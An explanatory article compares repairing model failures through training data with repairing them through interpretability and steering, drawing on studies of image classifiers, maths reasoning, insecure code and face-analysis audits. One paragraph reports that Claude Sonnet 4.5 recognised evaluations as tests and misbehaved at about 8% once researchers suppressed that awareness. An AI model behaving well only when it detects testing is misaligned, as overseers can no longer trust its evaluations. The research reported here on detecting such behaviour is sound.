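# Repairing AI model failures: changing the training data or analysing the model's internals

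## Two ways to repair a model, and how to judge a repair

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a large set of examples or earns a high score from a reward signal. Because nobody writes the behaviour down as rules, developers can't repair a specific failure by correcting a faulty line of code. They can change the examples, the labels or the reward and train the model again, which is called a data intervention. Or they can search inside the model for the parts that produce the failure, which is called mechanistic localisation, and then alter those parts. Localisation belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained models compute.

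Suppose an American wholesaler uses a language model to extract delivery dates from suppliers' emails. Nine in ten emails come from American firms, which write the month first, and the rest come from European firms, which write the day first. A German supplier promises goods on "04/07", meaning July 4. The model returns April 7, and the warehouse expects the delivery about three months too early.

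Engineers who take the data route search the training set and find only forty day-first emails among ten thousand. They collect a few thousand more, check the labels and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Engineers who take the internal route run one email through the model twice, first with a German address and then with an Ohio one. At each layer (a stage of the computation), they compare the activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes an input. If a clear difference between the two runs appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last ones, the model would be encoding the sender's country without using it to work out the date. The engineers could then try to strengthen that signal and leave the training data alone.

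Finding a fault, explaining it and repairing it are separate jobs. The wholesaler found the fault when a lorry failed to arrive. The shortage of day-first emails explains the fault only if it caused the errors, and new data might fix the errors even if the engineers had the cause wrong. Either route can help with any of these jobs. For example, counting the training examples or inspecting the activations can expose a gap before any delivery goes wrong. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of internal methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into diagnosis and intervention, and criticise earlier surveys for often failing to separate the two.

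Some of the best repairs combine the two routes. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write insecure code. They tested each layer for information that distinguishes vulnerable code from safe code, and found that it can be spread over several layers and weaker near the output, which is where the usual fine-tuning methods draw it from. They used this finding to design a training method that, across five code models, raised the rate of code that was both secure and correct by an average of 11.9% over strong earlier methods.

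### Where failures come from

The misread dates have at least four possible causes. The training set may contain too few relevant cases, as the count of forty suggests. The labels may be wrong, if American annotators entered European dates month first; in systems that learn from a reward, a faulty reward has the same effect. The model may rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but has no real link to it. For example, if nearly every training email that quoted prices in dollars was American, the model may read dates in any email with a dollar sign as month-first, and will then misread those from a German firm that invoices in dollars. Finally, the data may be adequate but the computation faulty, which would explain why the model gets the delivery date wrong even though it answers correctly when asked how Germans write dates.

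Insecure code offers evidence of that last kind of failure. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) tested a range of language models on writing secure code and repairing vulnerable code, and concluded that recognising a vulnerability does not mean being able to act on it. Sandoval (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool*, describes a model that could explain the exact vulnerability it had just written. He and his co-authors traced the security-related information through the model's layers. The information was present from the early layers but had no effect until the last, where the pressure to produce well-formatted output overrode it. Judged by its code alone, such a model seems never to have learned about security, so a team might spend months collecting training data that the model does not need.

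### Representative data and balanced data

The obvious remedy for missing cases is representative data, but *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes two conflicting meanings of the term. A sample can be a reflection of the population, with each kind of case in its true proportion, or it can provide coverage, with enough of every relevant kind, whatever the proportions. In the broad sense, training data is representative if its mix of cases matches, or adequately covers, what the model will encounter in use. Balanced data is a narrower term for data in which chosen groups appear equally often, whatever their share in the world.

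For the wholesaler, 10,000 training emails in true proportion would be 9,000 American and 1,000 European. A balanced set would hold 5,000 of each. Suppose the proportional set yields an error rate of 2% on American emails and 20% on European ones, and the balanced set yields 4% and 6%. With nine American emails to every European one, the average error in use is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8% for the first model and 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6 = 4.2% for the second. Balancing slightly raises the average error but greatly reduces it for European emails, the worst-served group. The set is also balanced only across the categories the engineers chose to count. If all 5,000 European emails are German, the model still has no examples from Swedish firms that put the year first.

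The figures are invented, but Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the same trade-off on US census data. They trained models to predict income in California from samples of 31,306 people, using either a proportional sample, which matched the data by age, sex and race, or a coverage sample, which favoured people in sparse regions of the data. The proportional sample gave lower squared error on other Californians (0.79 against 0.83), but the coverage sample gave smaller disparities between White people (62.2% of the California data) and Native Americans (0.9%). Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage model did better in 41 of the 50 places. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that coverage sampling helps a minority only where its members lie in the sparse regions.

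European law does not fully adopt either meaning. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as far as possible free of errors and complete, all "in view of the intended purpose". Developers must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, and must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The article does not require equal numbers. Recital 67 of the Act extends the standard to labels, so a dataset with every kind of email but the wrong dates would not meet it.

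The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can prove that a sample reflects a population whose distribution is unknown. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot rarely know the distribution of what people will ask it. For this reason, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard recommend that developers keep monitoring a system after release.

### The tools of each route

A language model's activations at one layer form a long list of numbers that define a point in a space of many dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. One way to find a "day-first" direction is to average the activations over many day-first emails and subtract the average over many month-first emails. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled activations, that predicts whether a concept is present.

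Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Models appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to separate these concepts. It rebuilds each activation vector x as a weighted sum of features, x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, under a constraint that keeps most of the weights a at zero. People then try to label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The method needs no labelled data, so it can find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

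Ablation means switching off or removing an internal component to see what changes. If the date errors disappear when the engineers switch off one attention head (a component that moves information between words), that head contributes to them. Steering changes behaviour without retraining. While the model runs, the engineers add a multiple of a direction v to the activations x, giving x + αv, or subtract it to suppress a behaviour. The multiplier α has to be large enough to have an effect, but a value that is too large can damage the rest of the output.

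Data attribution instead estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, call this a fundamental open problem. An exact answer would require retraining the model without each example in turn. Influence functions, a widely used shortcut, estimate the effect of that retraining mathematically. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested them by training one model with a set of examples that had a chosen property and another without that set, so that the right answer was known. The examples that influence functions picked out were relevant on average but did not always have the property. An engineer who deleted the top-ranked examples could therefore remove harmless data and leave the cause in place.

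### Five tests of a repair

In *Interventions*, lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, Wong (2022) says a fix should correct the model's output on the input it got wrong and on similar inputs, while leaving its output on distant inputs unchanged. A team that will keep using the repaired model also needs to check how durable the fix is and what it costs.

The repair rate is the share of earlier errors that the repair corrects, which researchers have measured for image classifiers and for mathematical reasoning. If the wholesaler's model misread 200 European emails last month and the repaired model reads 150 of them correctly, the rate is 75%. The rate means little if the engineers used the same 200 emails to make the repair, so the second test is success on unseen cases, such as emails from suppliers whose emails weren't used in the repair. A regression is an input that the model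 handled correctly before the repair and gets wrong after it. If the model receives 9,000 American emails a month and misreads 2% of them, it reads 8,820 correctly before the repair. A repair that causes it to misread 120 of those has a regression rate below 1.4%, but cancels four fifths of the gain of 150 European emails.

Fine-tuning can fail on any of these counts. Wong notes that it tends to overfit, so the correction may not reach similar inputs and may disturb unrelated ones. Training on the original data as well limits the disturbance, but it takes more training and is possible only if the team still has that data. Balanced data does not guarantee success either. In his example, a model estimates age from photographs of celebrities, in which most of the women are young and most of the men are old. Fine-tuning it on a small, perfectly balanced set reduced the bias but did not remove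 it.

Durability matters because makers rarely stop training a model. If the wholesaler later fine-tunes its model to extract prices too, the date correction may fade, and a steering vector calculated for the old parameters may not work with the new ones. Neither route always takes less compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining just to check its data attributions. A steering vector can come from a single pair of prompts, while a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train before anyone can use it.

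### The dispute over mechanistic analysis

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that more than a decade of mechanistic work has produced almost nothing. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing molecules. They argue that a leading model's weights fill terabytes, whereas a useful explanation must be short enough for a person to understand. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model would probably have sufficed. Compression also leaves out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies. The disappointing results they list include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision but barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. An analysis of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters,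 took months, and the components it identified performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size is strongest against attempts to explain a whole model. Repairing the dates requires finding only one cause and describing it well enough to act on. The point about rare cases also applies to repairs, since a fault located on typical emails may take another form in odd ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend one family of internal methods, representation engineering, which identifies and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering is one such method, so they object far more to tracing neurons and circuits than to editing activations.

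Sandoval defends analysing the model's internals. He writes that the usual cycle of collecting examples and fine-tuning changes billions of parameters to correct a behaviour whose cause nobody has located, and puts unrelated abilities at risk. His team found the layer where the security signal lost its effect, then added a separate steering vector there for each type of vulnerability. He reports that this cut insecure code by 74% in the best case, with almost no overhead and no fine-tuning. He concedes that other faults may not be confined to one layer and that people may find ways round the steering.

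The most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders, a tool for analysing a model's internals, came from specialists in them. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by tricks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new tricks. Probes restricted to about twenty sparse-autoencoder features learned the training cases but did distinctly worse on the new ones. The team stepped back from basic research on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders had still been useful in revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, a fault the team then repaired by cleaning the data.

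Even that success may not require the tool. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance.

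In the discussion of the DeepMind results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment had tested the wrong use of internal methods. He thought they matter most when no available data can isolate the fault. For instance, it may be very hard to build examples that distinguish a model that reports what it computes to be true from one that reports what the listener believes. His demonstration removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using gender labels, though he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Another participant doubted that suitable data would often be unavailable if developers put as much effort into making it as into interpretability. Whether good data can be obtained will differ from one failure to the next.

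Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) gives up complete reverse-engineering as the team's main aim. It proposes judging methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks, and trying the simplest method first. The team writes that fine-tuning or better data is often enough. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for discovering the unexpected, but a purpose-built dataset usually works better when researchers already know what they are looking for.

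The DeepMind team's example of a job for internal methods is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them as tests. Realistic enough test data was hard to make, so Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, and misconduct appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The DeepMind team says it is still difficult to verify that such a change in behaviour results from suppressing the awareness and is not a side effect of the steering.

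## Direct comparisons: image classifiers and mathematical reasoning

The two sides in that dispute mostly cite different methods applied to different failures, so their results are hard to compare. For image classifiers, however, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) directly compares 16 repair methods on the same five models under the same rules. It was presented at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026. The failures are simple misclassifications, such as labelling a photograph of a cat as a dog.

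The smallest model has 8 layers and reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). The largest has 249 layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The other three are a face classifier (UTKFace) and two models that recognise ten kinds of object in small pictures, one trained on CIFAR10 and one on CIFAR10S, a variant that mixes colour and grey images.

You et al. found 36 published methods and dropped 19 that they could not reproduce or adapt. They also found that some earlier evaluations had used part of the test data to make the repair. In their own experiments, they used one pool of images for repairs, a separate pool to choose the best version of each repaired model, and a third to measure success. They ran every method three times on each dataset.

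### Three places to intervene

Whole-model methods assume that the fault lies in the data or the training process, and most of them retrain or fine-tune all the parameters. FSGMix, for example, estimates the distribution of the failing images from a small sample. It then makes two copies of each training image, altered according to that estimate, and fine-tunes the model on the enlarged set.

Layer-level methods change one part of the network. 3M-DNN divides the model into sub-networks and searches for the smallest change to a sub-network that corrects the output, using a program that formally verifies the network's behaviour. Verification takes so much computation that You et al. limited the method to repairing one sub-network per model, and it ran out of memory on ImageNet.

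Neuron-level methods first look for the individual weights responsible for a failure. I-REPAIR uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the model's error. It selects the weights that strongly affect the failing images but have little effect on the images the model gets right, then trains only those weights. It is intended for teams that no longer have the training set and can get only a few new examples.

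On average, the whole-model group did better on repairs and accuracy. The accuracy figures are relative changes, so a gain of 0.17% would raise a model's accuracy from 86.22% to about 86.37%.

| Kind of method | Earlier errors repaired | Relative change in accuracy | Regressions, as a share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
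| Layer-level | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

None of these repair rates is high. You et al. obtained 63 usable results, each for one method applied to one dataset. Only 11 showed the method repairing more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of those 11 were among the 25 results for whole-model methods, and the other was among the 38 results for the other two groups of methods.

### How a repair can lower accuracy

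I-REPAIR's result on CIFAR10 shows that a method can correct many errors and still make a model less accurate. The original model classified 86.22% of the 5,000 test images correctly and got about 689 wrong. I-REPAIR corrected 19.59% of those errors, or about 135 images, but introduced errors on 7.36% of all the test images, or about 368. The repaired model therefore got about 233 more images wrong, and its accuracy fell to roughly 81.6%. As with the wholesaler's American emails, a small regression rate outweighed the corrections because the original model was right far more often than it was wrong.

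This calculation treats the repair rate as a share of the model's earlier errors, although the paper's printed formula divides the number of repaired images by all test images. Under the printed formula, 19.59% would mean about 980 repairs, but the model had made only 689 errors. The best result on MNIST would also be impossible, since it is a repair rate of over 70% for a model that misread about 2% of the digits. The formula for regressions also divides by all test images, but the values reported for it are plausible.

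Of the 16 methods, those that changed the model most tended to fix the most errors and introduce the most new ones. Editable Training, a whole-model method that rewrites the training objective, corrected 36.49% of errors but turned 12.39% of the test images from right to wrong. GenMuNN, a neuron-level method that makes small random changes to suspicious weights, repaired nothing on four of the five datasets and caused almost no new errors. You and colleagues suggest easing this trade-off by combining the repaired model's predictions with the original's. In their detailed example, a repair of the face classifier, this reduced new errors and kept accuracy fairly high, but it does not remove the cause of those errors.

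Repairs also had side effects that accuracy does not measure. 3M-DNN widened the performance gap between racial groups on the face dataset by 44%, while INNER, a neuron-level method that tries to align the internal features of failing images with those of normal images, narrowed it by about a third.

### What the whole-model average contains

The study grouped its methods by how much of the model they alter, and some whole-model methods do not change the data, so the headline result is weaker evidence for better data than it first appears. One such method, Apricot, trains about twenty extra models on different parts of the training set. It then directly edits weights throughout the original model, shifting them towards those of the extra models that classify a failing image correctly and away from those that misclassify it. Apricot achieved the repair rate of over 70% on MNIST, and without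 that result the whole-model average would drop from 14.8% to about 12%.

HUDD combines both routes. It computes heatmaps of the network's internal response to each failing image and groups images with similar heatmaps, assuming that the failures in each group share a cause. It then selects similar images from the repair pool and retrains the model on them. HUDD raised accuracy on CIFAR10S by about 5% and ranked among the top three methods for accuracy on four of the five datasets, but in every case it made the models easier to fool with deliberately altered images. Some of the study's larger accuracy gains therefore came from a method that uses internal analysis to choose data, although FSGMix gave the most consistent gains, raising accuracy slightly on every dataset.

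The comparison is uneven in other ways. The layer-level average is based on six results from two methods. HUDD, FSGMix and two other whole-model methods could use the additional images in the repair pool, which most neuron-level methods don't use. Some of the whole-model methods' advantage may therefore come from having more data, although I-REPAIR also had those images and still lowered accuracy severely on four datasets.

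Neither approach is clearly faster. On CIFAR10, Apricot took 227 hours, HUDD nearly seven hours, I-REPAIR 36 minutes and FSGMix 13 minutes. On ImageNet, HUDD took 12 hours and I-REPAIR more than 144.

It is also uncertain how far the results extend to larger models. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on the digit model to 2.62% on CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne, which searches for better values for a few suspicious weights, repaired at most about 0.3% of errors on ImageNet. HUDD, FSGMix and a third method that changes the training images performed better on ImageNet. The larger models were tested on harder datasets, so the study cannot separate the effect of model size from that of dataset difficulty. It tested only image classifiers, not language models.

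### Localised and distributed failures

A repair to one part of a model can succeed only if the failure depends on that part. A failure is localised if correcting the computation at one place restores the right answer, and distributed if the error travels by several paths, so that it continues along the others when one is corrected. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to measure how localised or distributed failures are, then tested whether this predicts how well repairs work.

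They gave three open language models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) 677 school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem they made a variant with the same answer, either by changing the characters' names or by changing how the numbers were written, for example replacing "60%" with "60 percent". They counted a flip when a model solved the original and failed the variant. Qwen flipped on 28.8% of the problems, Llama-3 on 33.5% and Mistral on 45.1%. New number formats caused far more flips than new names. Mistral's flip rate was 63.1% for number formats and 27.3% for names.

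To locate the failures, Han and colleagues used activation patching on 60 flipped problems per model. They ran the model on both versions of a problem and saved the activations. Then they ran the variant again, replacing the activations for the altered words at one layer with those from the original. If the model now answered correctly, the failure depended on the activations they had replaced. Patching corrected the answers to 43 of the 60 problems in Llama-3, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen.

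Each layer of these models has attention heads and an MLP part, which processes each word's activations separately. In a second test, called ablation, Han and colleagues switched off one part at a time and noted which failed problems the model then solved. They call a model's failures localised if patching fixes more than half of them. If patching fixes fewer than a tenth, they call the failures distributed when switching off attention parts fixes more problems than switching off MLP parts, and entangled when the reverse is true. By these rules, Llama-3's failures are localised, Mistral's are distributed and Qwen's are entangled.

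The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" rests on small differences in the number of rescued problems, 27 against 21 for Mistral and 24 against 29 for Qwen. A problem counts as rescued if switching off a part in any one of 28 or 32 layers produces the right answer, which could easily happen by chance. Each model also gets a single label, although patching failed on 17 of Llama-3's 60 problems, and some of those failures may be distributed. The evidence for a contrast between Llama-3 and the other two models is much stronger.

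Han and colleagues then tried two repairs on each model. One was to fine-tune only the layers they had identified in the analysis, which in Llama-3 were three layers with 8.2% of the parameters. The other was to steer the model with the average difference between its activations on original problems and on variants. For Llama-3, fine-tuning recovered 11.3% of the flipped problems and steering 12.2%. Both recovered 7.2% for Qwen, and for Mistral fine-tuning recovered 4.9% and steering 5.2%. Han and colleagues also tried ROME on Qwen, which edits one layer's weights to change a stored association. ROME left the model slightly worse, with a net loss of two answers in 180, and most of the edited outputs were malformed.

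The order of the results fits the prediction that localised failures are easier to repair. But three models are a small sample, and the gap between Llama-3 (27 of 222 problems repaired) and Qwen (14 of 195) could be chance, since a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The drop within Llama-3, from 72% of failures rescued by patching to 12% repaired, may be more instructive. Patching copies activations from a run in which the model solved the same problem. A steering vector uses an average over many problems, because in use there is no correct run to copy from. Finding the layer where a failure can be interrupted is therefore much easier than finding a correction that works on new problems.

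*Fragile Reasoning* does not settle which route is better, because it includes no ordinary fine-tuning baseline, such as training the whole model on reworded problems. Without that baseline, or one with layers chosen at random, nobody can tell how much the internal analysis contributed to the 11.3%. Han and colleagues also don't report how many previously correct answers the fine-tuning and steering broke, and the image study showed how much that can matter.

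### Finding the right text for a failing model

In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) changed the training data to address failures in mathematical reasoning. They also began by locating the failures, but they looked in the text the model writes rather than its activations. Their models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model samples several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

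Wang and Chen searched the sampled answers for short phrases that predict failure. In OLMo2-1B, a small model whose training data is public, answers to GSM8K problems that contained "Let's recheck" were correct only 5.6% of the time. In stronger models, the phrases often named a specific operation, such as "the inverse of A". The phrases accompany failures but do not cause them. For 46% of the affected questions, at least one of the model's five sampled answers was correct, so it could often have done better. Over one reinforcement learning run, accuracy on the practice problems rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of answers with a failure phrase stayed between 5% and 7%.

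For the repair, they searched OLMo2's training text for the phrases and extracted a passage of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) around each match. They trained the base model further on 35 million tokens of these passages, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. They trained a control model on the same amount of text, retrieved with neutral phrases such as "step 1".

The benefit depended on when the text was added. OLMo2's pretraining ends with a stage called mid-training, which is rich in mathematics. When Wang and Chen added their targeted text before that stage, the final model solved 38.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 36.2% for the control and 37.4% for a model with no additional text. When they added it to the finished base model, the figures were 60.6%, 60.0% and 59.3% respectively. These are averages of three runs, and single runs vary by about one point either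 way. The two-point lead over the control in the first setting is therefore suggestive, but the 0.8-point lead over no additional text is within the noise. Across all settings, the targeted text beat the control in 10 of 11 cases, though most of those are single runs.

A simpler data intervention worked equally well. Wang and Chen trained the finished base model on 35 million tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a curated collection of mathematical web pages, without any diagnosis. It scored 60.7% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for the targeted text. They accept that using a good collection takes fewer resources where one exists, but they see an advantage for their method on failures that nobody has collected text for, such as failing to recover from an error the model has itself detected.

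The method also improved this kind of recovery least. After the repair, OLMo2-1B's answers with "Let's recheck" were correct 6.3% of the time, hardly more than before, and the model wrote the phrase almost four times as often. Named operations improved far more. In Qwen3-4B, answers with "the inverse of A" went from never correct to correct half the time. Wang and Chen explain the difference by arguing that a missing operation has a definite correct procedure, which the retrieved text can supply. Rechecking also requires identifying what went wrong in that particular problem, which no passage from the web can supply.

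In the control, neutral text raised OLMo2-1B's success rate after failure phrases by almost as much as targeted text did. Wang and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the gain in accuracy to targeting the diagnosed failures alone. Increasing the retrieved text from 35 million tokens to a billion lowered OLMo2-1B's score from 38.2% to 33.4%. Qwen3-4B, tested before reinforcement learning, averaged 37.5% over eight benchmarks with no additional text, 40.5% with 35 million tokens and 18.8% with a billion.

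### Insecure code as a case for local repair

The best evidence for repairing a failure where it occurs comes from work on insecure code. In *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*, Sandoval and colleagues (2026) report that their single-layer diagnosis and steering repair, described earlier, held for five models from three architecture families and for six types of vulnerability. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* independently supports the first step of the diagnosis. It found internal representations that separate vulnerable from secure code more accurately than the models do when prompted. In *The Format-Reliability Gap*, Sandoval says he still wants to know whether the single-layer account holds for other architectures and sizes, and whether steering vectors for different vulnerabilities interfere with each other when several risks arise at once.

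Sandoval and colleagues conclude that insecure code is "an interpretability problem, not a training artifact". *Broken by Default* (2026) partly agrees. Five models detected 70 of 89 flaws when reviewing their own insecure code, so the models contain much of the necessary knowledge. But the paper suggests that the habit of writing insecure code comes from the training data, because most C code on the internet lacks checks for overflow when it allocates memory. An explicit instruction to write secure code improved results by an average of only 4 percentage points. The two accounts are compatible, because a model may learn the habit from bad examples and the last layer may be where that habit overrides its knowledge of security. Finding the layer where a fault takes effect gives little evidence of where the fault came from, and neither study retrained a model on cleaner code to test whether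 the training data was the cause.

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) test internal repair and fine-tuning on the same failures, which *Fragile Reasoning* does not do. They sampled safe and vulnerable Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the model's attention heads one at a time to find which affected its preference for the safe version. Steering those heads towards safety made the code safer but often broke it. Their method, DuoSteer, therefore adds a second steering direction, towards working code, at the heads that matter most for correctness. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model on 5,000 of its own safe and correct programs, 1,000 for each type of vulnerability.

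In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of programs with a detected vulnerability, and the second is the percentage that did what the task asked.

| Type of vulnerability | Before repair | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder) | 32.9 / 72.9 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
| Cross-site scripting (a web page runs an attacker's script) | 54.9 / 90.2 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
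| Code injection (input that the program executes as code) | 51.0 / 25.5 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (loading data that can trigger hidden commands) | 64.7 / 58.8 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

Fine-tuning made two of the five problems worse and reduced correctness in four. DuoSteer cut the average vulnerability rate from about 42% to 16%, while fine-tuning cut it to 37%. DuoSteer also raised average correctness. Of these comparisons, this one most clearly favours internal repair over new data.

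The comparison slightly favoured DuoSteer, though. Yan and Yao tuned it separately for each vulnerability and chose the best settings on the same questions they report, whereas the fine-tuning used one dataset for all five. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still beat the unrepaired model on four of the five types. Each type has only 51 questions, or 70 for path traversal, so a single program changes most of these figures by about two percentage points. Yan and Yao also tested only plain fine-tuning, not a specialised method such as the one by Huang and colleagues, which draws on several layers during training. DuoSteer needs data too, because it uses thousands of matched programs to find its heads and directions.

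Yan and Yao's analysis also fits poorly with a failure at a single layer. Linear probes distinguished safe from vulnerable code best at layers 9 to 11 of 32 for four of the five vulnerabilities, and at the last layer for the fifth, certificate checks. The heads that influenced the outcome were scattered through the network. How well a probe could read the distinction from a head was almost unrelated to how much that head mattered, with correlations no stronger than 0.072 in either direction. Steering the heads that probes ranked highest reduced cross-site scripting only from 54.9% to 52.9%, while the same kind of steering at heads identified by switching them off reduced it to 17.6%. An engineer who chooses where to make a repair by looking for the strongest probe signal could easily choose the wrong place.

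Neither repair improved the overall balance of safety and correctness for path traversal, and Yan and Yao found that the heads they could identify had little causal influence on this flaw. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* lists it among the vulnerabilities where the gap between recognising a flaw and avoiding it is most visible, and attributes the difficulty to the several steps a correct defence requires. In a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer did lower the path traversal rate slightly, from 28.6% to 25.7%.

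*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) combines fine-tuning with steering. The method fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure code, treats the resulting weight changes as directions, and adds them to the model at an adjustable strength. In the paper's 17 main test scenarios, it produced secure, working code more often than earlier methods on five of six models. The best strength differed between models, and setting it too high made the results worse.

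## Face analysis and health care: missing groups and wrong labels

Some models work well for most people and fail mainly on particular groups. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured this for three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold Face++. Customers send in a picture and get back a label, so Buolamwini and Gebru could count errors but could not see the training data or the models' parameters.

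Buolamwini and Gebru first needed a new test set, because the existing ones contained too few dark-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, about 22 of the 500 public figures (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold a large share of the seats. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. They classed types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

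The first four columns of figures show the percentage of each group that the products misclassified in April and May 2017. The last column shows the result for darker-skinned women in a second audit in August 2018.

| Product | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
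| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Microsoft's product was wrong on only 6.3% of all faces in 2017, an average that hides most of this problem. Breaking the errors down by sex alone or skin type alone would also have understated it.

Differences in photo quality could have produced the same pattern, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included people of all skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. They concluded that image quality did not fully explain the gap, but they did not claim that skin colour alone explained it. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data. This remained a hypothesis,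 because they had documented the imbalance only in public benchmarks and the vendors had not described their training sets.

### What the vendors changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test on the same portraits. They had not shared the set with any company, but the first paper gave enough detail to rebuild it, so a vendor could have tuned its new version to the test. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates had also fallen, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the vendors had not achieved the improvement by making results worse for everyone else.

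Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. These error rates suggest that public naming had pushed the other three companies to act, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's products in 2017.

The vendors' explanations do not separate the effect of better data from that of other changes. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark datasets, begun collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. In the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, IBM's Ruchir Puri said the new model had half a million images "with balanced types" and a different underlying neural network. He added that the work had taken eight or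 nine months and was not specifically a response to the audit. Megvii gave the least explanation of the three in the English-language sources that Raji and Buolamwini searched. Better data probably helped a good deal, but the audits do not measure how much, and neither Microsoft nor IBM published results for the old model trained on the new data, which would show the data's contribution.

IBM's figures also show why a vendor's test of its own repair needs checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the audit, but it counted only answers in which the model was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0%.

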